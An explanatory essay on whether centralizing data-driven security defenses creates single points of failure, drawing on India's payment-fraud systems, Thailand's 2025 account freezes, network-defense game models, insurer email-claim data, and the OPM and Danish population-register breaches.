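# Do Comprehensive Data-Driven Defenses Create Single Points of Failure?

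## What makes part of a defense a single point of failure?

A data-driven defense is a security system that collects and analyzes data about many people, machines or transactions. Banks use them to catch fraud, and network operators use them to catch intruders. India's National Cyber Coordination Centre, for example, monitors internet metadata (who connected to what and when, not what they sent) and warns the organizations concerned, according to The Pioneer's *Govt sets up India Digital Payment Intelligence Corp to contain cyber frauds* (2026).

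Data-driven defenses usually improve with more data, so their owners have a reason to pool what they hold. Pooling data is one form of centralization, which means placing the data, the model that scores it, or the power to act on the score in one organization or system. Centralization could create single points of failure, which are components whose failure or capture brings down everything that depends on them. A centralized defense might stop more attacks under normal conditions but still leave a country worse off if such a component fails or is captured.

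### A running case: payment fraud in India

Money, including stolen money, moves between bank accounts in India within seconds. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), victims reported 260,000 digital payment frauds worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021, and 2.8 million worth ₹229 billion in 2025. In most of these frauds, the fraudster persuades the victim to send the money, then moves it through "mule" accounts, which exist to pass on stolen funds. Victims recover little, so the defense has to work before the payment goes through.

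The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, built a registry of suspect entities that joins records from telecom operators and the national cybercrime centre, according to CIO Insider's *RBI's AI Tool to Detect Fraud in Real Time* (2025). The registry has run since August 2025. The Finance Ministry told parliament in July 2026 that seven banks also share data to train fraud-detection models. TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026) reproduces the answer in full.

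Models then turn the data into scores. Twenty-nine banks already use MuleHunter.AI, a shared model from the Reserve Bank of India's innovation arm that rates how likely an account is to be a mule. Another model would give the payer's bank a risk score for the payee before each payment goes through. The Reserve Bank's *Annual Report* (2026) schedules that model's completion for the financial year 2026-27.

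The last step is to act on the score. The National Payments Corporation of India, which operates the main instant-payment network, offers every bank a tool that raises alerts and declines transactions. The Department of Telecommunications runs a parallel service, the Financial Fraud Risk Indicator, which grades phone numbers as medium, high or very high risk. Banks connect their software to it and can automatically hold or reject payments involving risky numbers, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *RBI mandates adoption of DoT's telecom-based fraud detection system*.

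The government credits the phone-number indicator with preventing more than ₹50 billion of suspected fraud in its first fifteen months, according to Governance Now's *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud* (2026). Because this figure counts suspected fraud, it may include honest payments that banks stopped. It also doesn't account for fraudsters who tried again from another number. Reported losses tripled to ₹228 billion in 2024, then leveled off at ₹229 billion in 2025. This timing is consistent with the new defenses helping, but it isn't enough to tell which defense stopped the rise, or whether something else did.

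The new Indian Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation is set to increase centralization by sharing fraud intelligence with banks in real time. It was running as a pilot in eight banks by September 2026, IANS reported in *IDPIC running on pilot basis in 8 banks to boost cyber resilience* (2026).

### The data store, the model and the channel

India's service has a data store, scoring models, and channels that carry out the response. A country could centralize any one of these and leave the others spread out. For example, twenty-nine banks can use the same model while each keeps its own customer records and decides for itself which payments to block. It helps to consider the three parts separately because they fail in different ways.

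A central data store attracts thieves. Someone who breaks into a national registry may take the records of everyone in it, rather than those of one bank's customers. The defense can keep running throughout, and its operators may not notice the theft for months. They also cannot undo the damage, because they cannot recall copied files and people cannot change their dates of birth. The economics of target value addresses the separate question of how many more attacks a larger store attracts.

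A central model can give every organization that uses it the same blind spots. If a pattern of transfers gets a low risk score at one bank, it gets a low score at every bank with the same model, so a fraudster needs to discover it only once. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) places this first among its levels of systemic risk from AI. Many organizations adopt one model, form a monoculture (a population that shares one product and so shares its flaws), and then make the same errors. The paper adds that separate models can also fail together if their makers trained them on similar data. It is conceptual and does not measure how often such failures happen.

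A shared fraud-detection model can be a single point of failure for a bank that has no other detection system. The Reserve Bank's deputy governor T. Rabi Sankar presented MuleHunter as a base for all banks, especially the many small ones that can't afford to build such a system, according to CoinGeek's *RBI rolls out AI-based model to tackle digital frauds*. Banks can still run their own detection on top. If MuleHunter stopped catching fraud, a small bank without its own system would have no detection left, while for a large bank that has one the failure might be only an inconvenience.

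When a defense acts through one central channel, a mistake there can disrupt many people at once, and someone who captures the channel can cause the same disruption on purpose. Thailand had such a disruption in September 2025, without any attacker. The country's technology-crime centre and its commercial banks had started to trace money further from known mule accounts, hoping to freeze it and return it to victims. Nation Thailand's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday to ease account freeze* (2025) reports that, according to the central bank, the wider search suspended many more accounts. The authorities flagged about 10,000 accounts a week that month. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) put the number of innocent people caught in the thousands, including market traders and small businesses.

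Mistaken freezes took longer to undo than to make. Of 100 complaints to the official hotline, staff could unfreeze only 11 accounts immediately, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact on innocent merchants* (2025). The central bank then introduced three rounds of checks a day, which cut the wait to between a few hours and a day. People whose accounts had not been frozen began to withdraw cash, and more merchants asked for cash. Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later attributed that month's unusual withdrawals to fear of the freezes and said that payments returned to normal by October. The harm spread well beyond the frozen accounts, but it ended within weeks because a bank can reverse a freeze. Someone who seized such a channel could freeze accounts on purpose,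 choose the day, and block the people trying to reverse the freezes.

### Failure, accident and attack

Part of a defense is a single point of failure if nothing else protects people when it stops, is wrong, or follows the wrong person's instructions. This is broader than the usual engineering definition, which TechTarget's *single point of failure (SPOF)* gives as one fault that can make an entire system stop operating. That definition suits a power supply but is too narrow for security, where a component can fail its users while running normally, as when a thief copies the database or the model fails to catch fraud.

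A simple safeguard can sometimes back up a fraud model. The Reserve Bank has proposed a one-hour delay on many personal transfers of ₹10,000 or more, during which the payer could cancel. The delay would apply whether or not any model scored the payment correctly. Transactions above ₹10,000 make up about 98.5% of reported fraud by value. The Reserve Bank concedes that fraudsters may persuade victims to use the option to skip the delay.

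A brittle system works well under expected conditions but fails suddenly and widely outside them, like a fraud model that catches nearly everything until the fraudsters change their method. This is different from being a single point of failure, since a very sturdy component can still be one if everything depends on it, and a brittle model does little harm if nobody relies on it. People fear components that are both.

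Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads to a large part of a system or strikes it all at once. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) describes the more familiar, spreading kind, in which the effects of a single failure somewhere in cyberspace widen until they are catastrophic. The other kind is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together from one shared cause. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at organizations around the world because they had all installed the same product, not because the failure spread between them. Responders can sometimes interrupt a spreading failure by cutting a connection, but they have no such chance when everything fails in the same hour.

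Accidents and attacks also need separate treatment, even when the damage looks the same. Accidents happen regardless of a component's value, but an attacker picks the most valuable component, waits for a bad moment, and tries again after failing. A long record of few accidents is therefore little evidence of how well a system would withstand a determined attacker. Accidents may well be more common. In *Strengthening resilience across an increasingly interconnected financial system*, Francis and Dixon, two British financial regulators, write that 27% of the incidents firms reported to the Financial Conduct Authority in 2025 came from a third party, such as a software or cloud supplier, and that 37% of those were cyber-related. That leaves nearly two-thirds of the supplier incidents with no cyber element. These figures count incidents, so they don't measure which kind does the most damage.

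### Average loss and tail loss

A small, exact calculation with invented numbers shows why people can disagree about whether a given centralized system is safer.

Suppose a hundred banks each hold an equal share of a country's customer records. Each bank has a 5% chance per year that a thief copies all its records, and a breach at one bank doesn't change the chance of a breach at another. On average, thieves copy five banks' records a year, or 5% of the total. Thieves breach at least one bank almost every year, but the chance that they breach all hundred in the same year is 0.05^100, or about 1 in 10^130.

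If the stores are merged and a strong security team cuts the yearly chance of a breach to 1%, the average loss falls to 1% of records a year, a fivefold improvement. But a single breach now exposes every record in the country, and the chance of at least one breach in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

| | Hundred separate stores | One merged store |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of records lost per year | 5% | 1% |
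| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 99.4% | 1% |
| Chance of losing a fifth or more of all records in a year | about 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of losing everything in a single year, at some point in a decade | practically zero | 9.6% |

The last two rows describe the tail loss, which is the size and probability of the worst outcomes. Merging made the tail loss worse even though it improved the average outcome.

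Which of these should count for more depends on how harm grows with the size of a breach. If losing one bank's store does 1 unit of harm and losing all hundred does K units, the expected harm is about 5 units a year with separate stores and 0.01 × K with a merged store. If harm were proportional to the number of records, K would be 100, and merging would reduce the expected harm from 5 units a year to 1. Merging is worse only if K is above 500, five times the proportional figure.

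A whole country's data could be a single point of failure. If everyone's details leak at once, no bank can use them to check who is calling, and the help lines clog much as they did in Thailand. Hacker and colleagues' marks of systemic risk include irreversible harm and collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms. On the other hand, criminals can exploit only so many stolen identities at a time, so the hundred-millionth record may add very little harm. Nobody has a good estimate of K for a whole country's data, and it would surely differ between phone numbers and medical files.

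After the financial crisis of 2007-2009, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied a version of the same problem among banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. Each bank lowers its own chance of failure by diversifying its investments. But when many banks diversify in similar ways, they hold much the same assets, and one shock can cause several of them to fail together. The banks in this model become alike but remain separate, so the example bears more on shared models than on merged stores.

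The calculation for the records rests on two assumptions that are easy to doubt. The first is that the merged store's yearly risk is only 1%. If merging attracts enough extra attacks to push that risk above 5%, the merged store is worse on average as well as in the worst case. The second is that the separate stores fail independently. If all hundred banks run the same software, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw turns up that opens every store, then the separate stores are as likely as the merged store to lose every record at once, and they still lose more on average.

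### What the dispute is about

British financial regulators have had to address this question because banks increasingly rely on the same few technology suppliers. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* says that such suppliers offer more resilience than firms' own technology can, but warns that no single firm can adequately monitor or manage the systemic risks that some of them pose. The Bank's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) considers how many firms use a service, which firms they are, and how essential the service is to what they do, and does not treat concentration as dangerous in itself. The regulators also hold that a supplier's failure is more dangerous when a larger share of the sector relies on it.

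People disagree about whether centralizing really lowers the average breach rate. Supporters think a specialist team with everyone's data protects better than a hundred overstretched ones, while skeptics suspect the rate stays low only until attackers turn to the new target. The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can contain the larger failures that centralizing makes possible, by limiting what one breach can take or what one bad instruction can do, without giving up the advantages of pooling.

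It takes a long time to learn from experience how likely a merged store is to be breached. A store with a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance of going ten years without a breach. A store with a 5% yearly risk, no safer than any of the hundred it replaced, still has a 60% chance. Ten years without a breach is therefore weak evidence of which risk a store has, so people on either side have to argue from how a system is built and from what has gone wrong elsewhere.

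## Why might one shared defense protect better than many separate ones?

Supporters of centralization start from the attacker-defender asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one way in but a defender must close them all. This asymmetry is hardest on small defenders, because each must look for the same holes with its own staff and budget.

### Finding the same hole first

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used a numerical example to illustrate the asymmetry between attack and defense. Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer for the Irish Republican Army, and Brian's job is to stop him. The software has a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours on average to find. Paddy tests for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug a year.

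In Anderson's example, Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours of testing a year. He finds 100,000 bugs in the first year, with a 10% chance that the one Paddy found is among them. After ten years Brian has found that bug, but Paddy has found nine more.

These figures are inconsistent. With ten million hours, Brian would find about 10,000 bugs and have a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. He would need a hundred million hours to find 100,000 bugs and have a 10% chance. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because the corrected odds are worse for Brian. Even with a hundred million hours a year, after ten years he would have only a 63% chance of having found any particular bug, and about a 1% chance of having found all ten of Paddy's.

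The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much pooling helps. Suppose a hundred organizations run this software and each tests it for a million hours a year. Each has a 0.1% chance of finding Paddy's bug on its own, but if they share all their findings, each has a nearly 10% chance of knowing about it. Pooling makes them almost a hundred times more likely to know about the bug, though Paddy still gets in nine times out of ten.

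Anderson considered ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy, the attacker, needs a hundred helpers, which is still far cheaper than Brian's defense. But if half the serious bugs are the same kind of memory error, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into working software) might eliminate them all at once. Developers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find its bugs. A central provider is well placed to do both, because it controls software that many organizations use. Anderson doubted that dominant vendors would bother, since tighter security makes work harder for the developers they want to attract. AI tools now make finding bugs cheaper for both sides, which could help either attackers or defenders more.

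### Why separate defenders do too little

Even a defender who could afford better protection may not buy it, because much of the benefit goes to others. In an example Anderson borrowed from the economist Hal Varian, a computer user might happily spend $100 on antivirus software for their own machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft.

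*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) uses a city's walls to illustrate three ways individual efforts combine. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives a formula for each case. Each member of a network chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Together these efforts produce a level of protection, H, also between 0 and 1. A member expects to lose pL(1 − H), where p is the chance of an attack and L is the loss if it succeeds. Full effort costs the member b. Members in the paper's model can also limit their own losses, for example by keeping backups, but the simpler version is enough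 to show the problem.

| Case | Protection H | Example from Grossklags and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | average of all efforts | An attacker tries to slow a file transfer that draws on many computers |
| Weakest link | lowest effort | One weak password lets an attacker into an organization's network |
| Best shot | highest effort | An attacker must shut down every route between two major points on the internet |

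Suppose a hundred firms each expect to lose $100,000 a year without protection, and full effort costs each firm $10,000. In the total-effort case, one firm's full effort raises average effort by only a hundredth, which saves that firm $1,000. So no firm pays, although each would be $90,000 better off if they all did.

In the weakest-link case, a firm gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful member, so the group can stay at any shared level of effort, including none. One firm with little to lose can leave everyone unprotected. If it expects to lose only $5,000, it won't spend $10,000 on defense, and the other ninety-nine firms' spending is wasted. A central defender could pay the $10,000 for that firm, which would make the others' spending effective.

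In the best-shot case, one firm's effort protects everyone. If that effort costs $10,000, some firm will probably pay and the rest will benefit without paying. If it costs $2 million, no firm will pay that much to save $100,000 a year, although together they would save $10 million.

India's MuleHunter resembles the expensive best-shot case. Anderson points out that the first copy of a chip or a software package may cost millions and later copies very little, and the same is true of a fraud model. Stolen money passes through mule accounts at several banks, and each bank sees only its own accounts, so pooled data can also reveal links that no bank could find by spending more on its own.

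However, these arguments support cooperation, which doesn't always need a central operator. A minimum standard with penalties can fix the weakest link. To fix the antivirus problem, Varian proposed making network operators pay for attacks from their networks, so that they would press their customers to install protection. The best-shot case does need someone to build the expensive tool, but each bank could run its own copy on its own data.

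A central defender also needs a reason to do the job well. Anderson compared cash-machine fraud across countries. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security. A central defender that doesn't pay for its failures might become careless too.

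It may also have other goals. Anderson imagined an American intelligence agency discovering a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese.

### When protection sends the attacker next door

In Varian's three cases, all members share one level of protection. Grossklags and colleagues added a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker hits only the least protected members. They meant it to cover attacks ranging from insider threats to very aggressive worms. A firm in this game only needs to be a little safer than another firm, and its spending may just shift the attack to that firm. Separate defenders can therefore spend too much as well as too little.

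*Contagion Risk and Network Design* (Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, 2015) models a network whose members each decide whether to buy protection. An attacker strikes one member, and the attack spreads through unprotected neighbors. In a star network, one hub links to every outer member and there are no other links. If protection has a moderate price, the best plan for this network is to protect only the hub, so that the attacker destroys a single outer member.

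Members who choose for themselves never end up protecting only the hub. The hub would pay the whole cost and receive only its own share of the benefit. If the price is too high for the hub, nobody buys protection and one attack destroys the whole network. If the price is low enough for the hub, the outer node that the attacker would strike buys protection too. The attacker then turns to the next node, which also buys protection, until every node has paid for protection that only the hub needed.

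Dziubiński and Goyal (2017) found in *How do you defend a network?* that leaving protection to the members can be very wasteful in other networks too. A central planner avoids both kinds of waste, but it does so partly by choosing which members to leave unprotected. That is easier to accept for computers in one company than for customers of different banks.

### One strong center against an attack that spreads

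A central planner must still decide where to put its defenses. *Attack, defence, and contagion in networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) treats this as a game between a designer and an adversary, and *Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015) explains how the game works.

The designer moves first, linking a set of nodes, which could be computers or organizations, and distributing a fixed number of defense units among them. The value of a connected group grows faster than its size. If a group of x nodes is worth x², twelve linked nodes are worth 144, while two separate groups of six are worth 72 in total.

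The adversary sees all this and then places a fixed number of attack units. Any undefended node under attack falls at once, and the attack spreads to every undefended node it can reach without passing through a defended one. The attack units then move on to defended nodes. At a node with a attack units and d defense units, the attack succeeds with probability

a^γ / (a^γ + d^γ)

where γ sets how much superior numbers count. If γ is 1, four attackers against four defenders have even odds, and eight against four succeed two times in three. The loser's units disappear. The winner keeps its units, and a winning attacker moves on to neighboring nodes.

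Goyal and Vigier found that in a wide variety of circumstances a network designer does best by building a star, in which one hub connects to every other node, and putting every defense unit on the hub. The hub is comparable to a payments operator that screens every transaction. In an earlier version of their paper, *Attack, Defense and Contagion in Networks*, the adversary responds by capturing the undefended outer nodes first and then sending everything against the hub.

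Dziubiński and colleagues illustrate the result with twelve nodes, four attack units and four defense units. The table gives the outcomes when a group of x nodes is worth x² and γ is 1. The last row applies the same rules to a layout they don't discuss, in which the two halves are not linked.

| Layout | Average value that survives | Average number of nodes that survive | Chance of losing everything |
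|---|---|---|---|
| One hub with all four defense units | 32 | 4 | 50% |
| Two linked hubs with two units each | 20 | 3 | 50% |
| Two unlinked halves, each with a hub and two units | 16 | 4 | 25% |

In the star, the attacker takes four outer nodes and then fights four against four at the hub. With two linked hubs, the attacker takes two outer nodes on each side and fights two against two at both hubs. If one hub falls, the winning attackers go on to attack the other. The second hub therefore doesn't reduce the chance of total loss, and it cuts the chance of saving all eight remaining nodes from 50% to 25%.

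Cutting the link between the halves stops the attack from crossing. This halves the chance of losing everything and leaves the average number of surviving nodes the same as in the star. But it also halves the average surviving value, because smaller groups are worth less per node. If connection added no value, the star would do no better on average than the unlinked halves, and its tail loss would be worse.

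The theorem behind the example compares only networks in which every node can reach every other, which excludes the unlinked halves. It also requires a large number of nodes and a number of attack units that is a whole multiple of the number of defense units, so the attacker is at least as strong as the defender. Under those conditions, the result holds for every γ and for any value that grows faster than size, though for a value like x² the theorem guarantees only that the star comes as close to optimal as one likes.

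Goyal and Vigier also found that several hubs, or several separate components, can be better, depending on how contests work, how value grows with size and how many units each side has. For example, suppose four defense units face one attack unit in the twelve-node network. With γ at 1, the formula gives an average saved value of 97 for a single hub and 89 for two linked hubs. With γ at 0.25, extra defenders barely improve the odds at any one hub, and a second hub is worth more because it gives another chance to stop the attacker. Two hubs then save an average of 75, against 71 for one.

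Concentrated defense is a poor choice against an attacker who can reliably overpower it. If eight attack units face four defense units and γ is 5, the stronger side nearly always wins. The hub falls 97% of the time, and the star saves a value of about 0.5 on average. Twelve unlinked nodes would save 4, because eight attack units can take only eight of them.

### Backups for the center

*Network Design and Defence* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2012) studies attacks that don't spread beyond the nodes they hit. The network's designer pays for each link and each defended node, and in the basic version wants the surviving nodes to stay connected.

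If defense always works, linking every other node to one defended hub is enough to keep the surviving nodes connected. Suppose a network has six nodes and an adversary can attack two of them. This star-shaped network needs five links and one defended node, while a network without any defense needs nine links to be sure of staying connected. The star is therefore cheaper whenever defending a node costs less than four links.

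If a defended node falls to an attack with probability π, the star stays connected with probability 1 − π. A network with two protected hubs, each linked to the other four nodes, stays connected with probability 1 − π², because the adversary has to remove both hubs. If π is 10%, the second hub raises the chance of staying connected from 90% to 99%. It requires three more links and one more defended node, which may be worthwhile for a national payment system.

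Dziubiński and Goyal couldn't solve the imperfect case in general, so this is an example rather than a theorem. It also assumes that the two hubs fail independently, which is doubtful if they run the same software.

A hub might also be under the attacker's control from the start. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) considers an adversary who may secretly control some nodes, without the designer knowing which. A single protected hub then guarantees much less, since in the worst case the hub itself is malicious. The designer may prefer a star with several protected nodes at its core.

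Security also means giving up connections. In *Secure and efficient networks*, Stupak (2023) values each node by its number of links, so a denser network is worth more. The attacker sees the network but not which nodes the defender protects, and compromises at most one node. Stupak confirms that the star gives the attacker the smallest expected gain, but finds that it is usually not the best choice for the defender.

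In a five-node example with two units of defense, each link adds 2 to the network's value. If a link costs 1, the attacker expects to gain about 0.7 from a star and 2.4 from a network in which every node links to every other, but the defender gets 7.6 from the fully linked network and only 3.3 from the star. The star is best only when a link costs more than 1.78, nearly all the value it adds. For very large networks, the fully linked one is always best because losing one node hardly matters.

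Stupak disagrees with Goyal and Vigier mainly because they assume different kinds of damage. In Stupak's model the attacker captures one node, whereas in Goyal and Vigier's the attacker can go on to capture the whole network. A strong center is therefore most useful against threats that spread from member to member, such as worms, and less useful against a fraudster who empties one account and can't use it to reach the next. Goyal and Vigier also assume the attacker has the same resources whatever network the designer builds, although real attackers may bring more to a richer target.

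### What insurance claims show about email

Email offers a rough test of whether pooled protection lowers the average loss. A company can run its own email server, often with Microsoft Exchange, or pay Google or Microsoft to host its email. Google and Microsoft each protect many customers with one security operation. Cyber insurers know which email service each of their customers uses and which customers make claims.

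At-Bay, one of these insurers, reported in its *2024 InsurSec Rankings Report* (2024) that its customers on Google Workspace, Google's hosted service, claimed 54% less often than the average for all email providers, and a third as often as customers on Microsoft 365, Microsoft's hosted service. Self-run Exchange had 55% more incidents than average, according to Mohave County's *Email-driven cyber claims rose nearly 25% in 2023*, a news article on the report. The data cover more than 55,000 policy-years (a policy-year is one customer insured for one year), according to the insurer's summary page, *2024 InsurSec Rankings* (2024).

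A second insurer, Coalition, found a similar ranking in 2023. Its Microsoft 365 customers were 133% more likely to file a claim than its Google customers, according to Dark Reading's *When It Comes to Email Security, the Cloud You Pick Matters*. The IT company Kinetics reports from the same data that companies with their own Exchange servers were almost three times as likely to file a claim as Google customers.

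| Email service | Claim rate at At-Bay (Google = 1) | Claim rate at Coalition (Google = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft 365 | about 3 | 2.3 |
| Self-run Exchange | about 3.4 | almost 3 |

Both insurers found that self-run email did worst, which supports pooling. But Microsoft 365 is also a pooled service, and its customers filed claims nearly as often as companies that ran their own servers. The choice of provider seems to have mattered more than whether a company used one.

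The gap between the providers was also unstable. According to At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*, claims from Google customers tripled within a year, while claims from Microsoft 365 customers rose by 65%. Google customers' claim rate was then 29% below average, and Microsoft customers' was 13% above. Microsoft customers therefore claimed about 1.6 times as often as Google customers, down from three times.

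The insurers' data could mislead because both companies count only their own customers, whom they choose. Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) attributes its customers' low claim rate, 73% below the industry average, partly to how it selects risks. Company size matters too, since businesses with revenue of $100 million to $500 million filed claims for email incidents more than three times as often as those under $25 million, according to an At-Bay press release on Business Wire. If larger companies tend to choose Microsoft, size could explain some of Google's advantage.

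Coalition reports in *It's Time to Say Goodbye to On-Premises Microsoft Exchange* that businesses that expose on-premises Exchange servers to the public internet are significantly more likely to have an incident. This may be because the servers have had many flaws, or because companies that put off replacing them are also careless in other ways.

Some of the losses have little to do with who runs the server. Financial fraud, which often depends on deceiving an employee, made up 61% of At-Bay's email-related claims in 2023. A customer can also undo protection that a provider supplies. In 7% of claims, At-Bay found errors in the settings that direct a company's incoming mail, which left its email security product useless.

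Claim rates also measure only the average loss, not the tail loss from a flaw that exposed all of a provider's customers at once.

Shared fraud detection needs a similar comparison, between banks that use a pooled model and comparable banks that don't. India's national totals can't provide one, because they combine the losses of banks that use MuleHunter with those of banks that don't. Even a bank-by-bank comparison could mislead, because the banks with the most fraud might join first, making the pool look worse than it is, or the best-run banks might, making it look better.

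## When does a central data store attract more attack than it can withstand?

Merging a hundred data stores also combines what an attacker could gain from each, which could attract a larger attack. Goyal and Vigier's model leaves out this effect because it holds the attacker's forces constant.

### The prize and the cost of reaching it

A system's target value is what an attacker gains by breaching it. An attacker who weighs costs will attack when the expected gain exceeds the cost of the attack, so a merged data store stays safe only if the cost of attacking it grows about as fast as its target value.

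Suppose a hundred stores each hold data worth $1 million to a thief, and each costs $2 million to breach, so none is worth attacking. Merging them creates a $100 million prize but also lets one team spend all hundred security budgets. If the cost of an attack rises in proportion to the budget, it reaches $200 million and thieves still stay away. If the cost rises with the square root of the budget, it rises only tenfold, to $20 million, and a successful thief makes $80 million.

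The merged store is safe only if breaching it costs at least fifty times as much as breaching a small one. If the cost of attack grows as a power of the budget, that power must be at least 0.85. With a power of 0.5, merging as few as five stores makes an attack profitable.

Lengthening an encryption key scales much better than this, because each added bit doubles the work of guessing the key but adds almost none for the defender. Searching for bugs scales much worse. A defender who finds a tenth of the bugs, as Brian could in a year in Anderson's example, only raises the average number of bugs an attacker must find to get one that still works from 1 to 1.1.

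The attacker also takes the easiest route. Strong encryption doesn't stop someone who can log in as an authorized user, and merging data tends to add authorized users because a bigger store is useful to more people. If each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of having a working password stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft is about 10% for a store with 100 users and 63% for a store with 1,000.

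Separate stores look safer in this example than they usually are. Many small organizations would cost far less to breach than their data is worth. A thief may also be able to reuse work from the first break-in. If all hundred stores run the same software, the first might cost $2 million to breach and each later one $10,000, for a total of about $3 million, compared with $20 million for the merged store.

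Records can be more valuable merged than separate, especially to spies. In 2015 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the American embassy in Beijing after hackers stole the personnel records of other federal agencies. The CIA kept its own records separately, but anyone with a list of embassy staff could look for people missing from the stolen records and suspect them of working for the CIA.

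### How much protection is worth buying

The best-known model of how much a defender should spend is in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland. A firm loses L if a thief gets its data, and without further protection the chance of that is v. Spending z lowers the chance to S(z, v), so the net benefit of the spending is

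(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, and that enough money can bring the chance of a breach as close to zero as the firm likes. For two broad families of S that meet these conditions, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × L. A firm with a 20% chance of losing $1 million should spend at most about $74,000.

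The 37% limit depends on those families. In *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Jan Willemson constructed a function that meets the same conditions but for which the best investment is half the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also assumed a firm that cares only about its average loss, and they excluded national assets and catastrophic losses. A national database may therefore justify spending much more than 37% of the expected loss.

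The model's most important assumption for centralization is that the chance of being attacked is fixed. The firm's spending affects only whether an attack succeeds, and a more valuable store draws no more attacks than a less valuable one. An extension of the model shows how much this assumption matters.

This example uses one of Gordon and Loeb's families, S = v / (αz + 1), where S is the chance that an attack succeeds, z is spending on security, and v is the chance of success if the owner spends nothing. We choose α so that spending $50,000 halves that chance. Each small store holds data worth $1 million to its owner and faces one serious attack a year, with v at 20%. The owner's best choice is to spend $50,000, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach. The merged store holds data worth $100 million and might face 1, 10 or 100 attacks a year. The table shows the best spending in each case,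 with rounded figures.

| | Spending on protection per year | Chance of a breach in a year | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred separate stores, one attack each | $5 million in total | 10% each | $15 million |
| Merged store, 1 attack | $0.95 million | 1% | $1.95 million |
| Merged store, 10 attacks | $3.1 million | 3.2% | $6.2 million |
| Merged store, 100 attacks | $9.4 million | 10% | $19.4 million |

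If attacks don't increase, merging is much cheaper, since spending falls to a fifth of the hundred stores' total and the merged store is a tenth as likely to be breached as any one of them. Merging remains cheaper until the merged store draws about sixty times as many attacks as a single small store. If attacks rise in proportion to the value held, merging is worse even on average.

The table's figures are also for an operator who bears the whole loss from a breach of the merged store. An operator who bears only a tenth of the loss, and faces one attack a year, would do best to spend about $270,000 instead of $950,000, which raises the chance of a breach from 1% to 3.2%. Agencies that hold citizens' records rarely bear anything close to the full loss when those records are breached.

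### Breaches through borrowed access

The resources attackers spend on a real breach aren't known directly, but how they got in gives some idea. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, held personnel files and background-check files for security clearances. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) describes how, in May 2014, attackers logged in with a contractor employee's username and password while the agency was trying to expel another intruder.

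The attackers copied background-check records on 21.5 million people that summer, personnel files on 4.2 million in December and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints early in 2015. The background-check forms ask about debts, drug use and foreign contacts. The agency noticed in April 2015, eleven months after the attackers got in. According to the committee, requiring a second proof of identity at login would have greatly hindered them. The fingerprints will identify the victims for life, but the identity protection that Congress extended in 2017 runs only through fiscal year 2026.

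Denmark's Central Person Register holds the name, address and national ID number of everyone who lives in the country, along with people who have died or moved abroad. In September 2026, someone used a small company's legal access to look people up for ten days. The company's account made more than 14 million attempts, 8.8 million of which returned a record, according to *‘A deeply serious incident’* (Constantin, 2026). That is about 80% of the register's roughly 11 million records, and more people than live in Denmark.

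No alarm stopped the lookups in Denmark's national population register, and officials noticed them only on the evening of October 2, when they came to bill the company, which pays for each lookup. The company was allowed to look up only people it had identified in advance, but evidently nothing enforced this rule. Denmark's data protection agency described a very large number of automated searches for valid ID numbers, according to *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people* (Martin, 2026). These numbers begin with the person's date of birth, which makes them easier to guess.

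The attack probably took little effort. *Denmark Data Breach Exposes 8.8M People* (Gonzales, 2026) cites reports from a week after the announcement that described a "123456" password and attack code generated by AI. Limiting the damage would also have taken little effort. Fourteen million lookups in ten days is about sixteen per second, and a cap of 10,000 a day on each company would have stretched them over nearly four years. People who had registered for name and address protection were not exposed. As of October 6, police had not identified or charged anyone.

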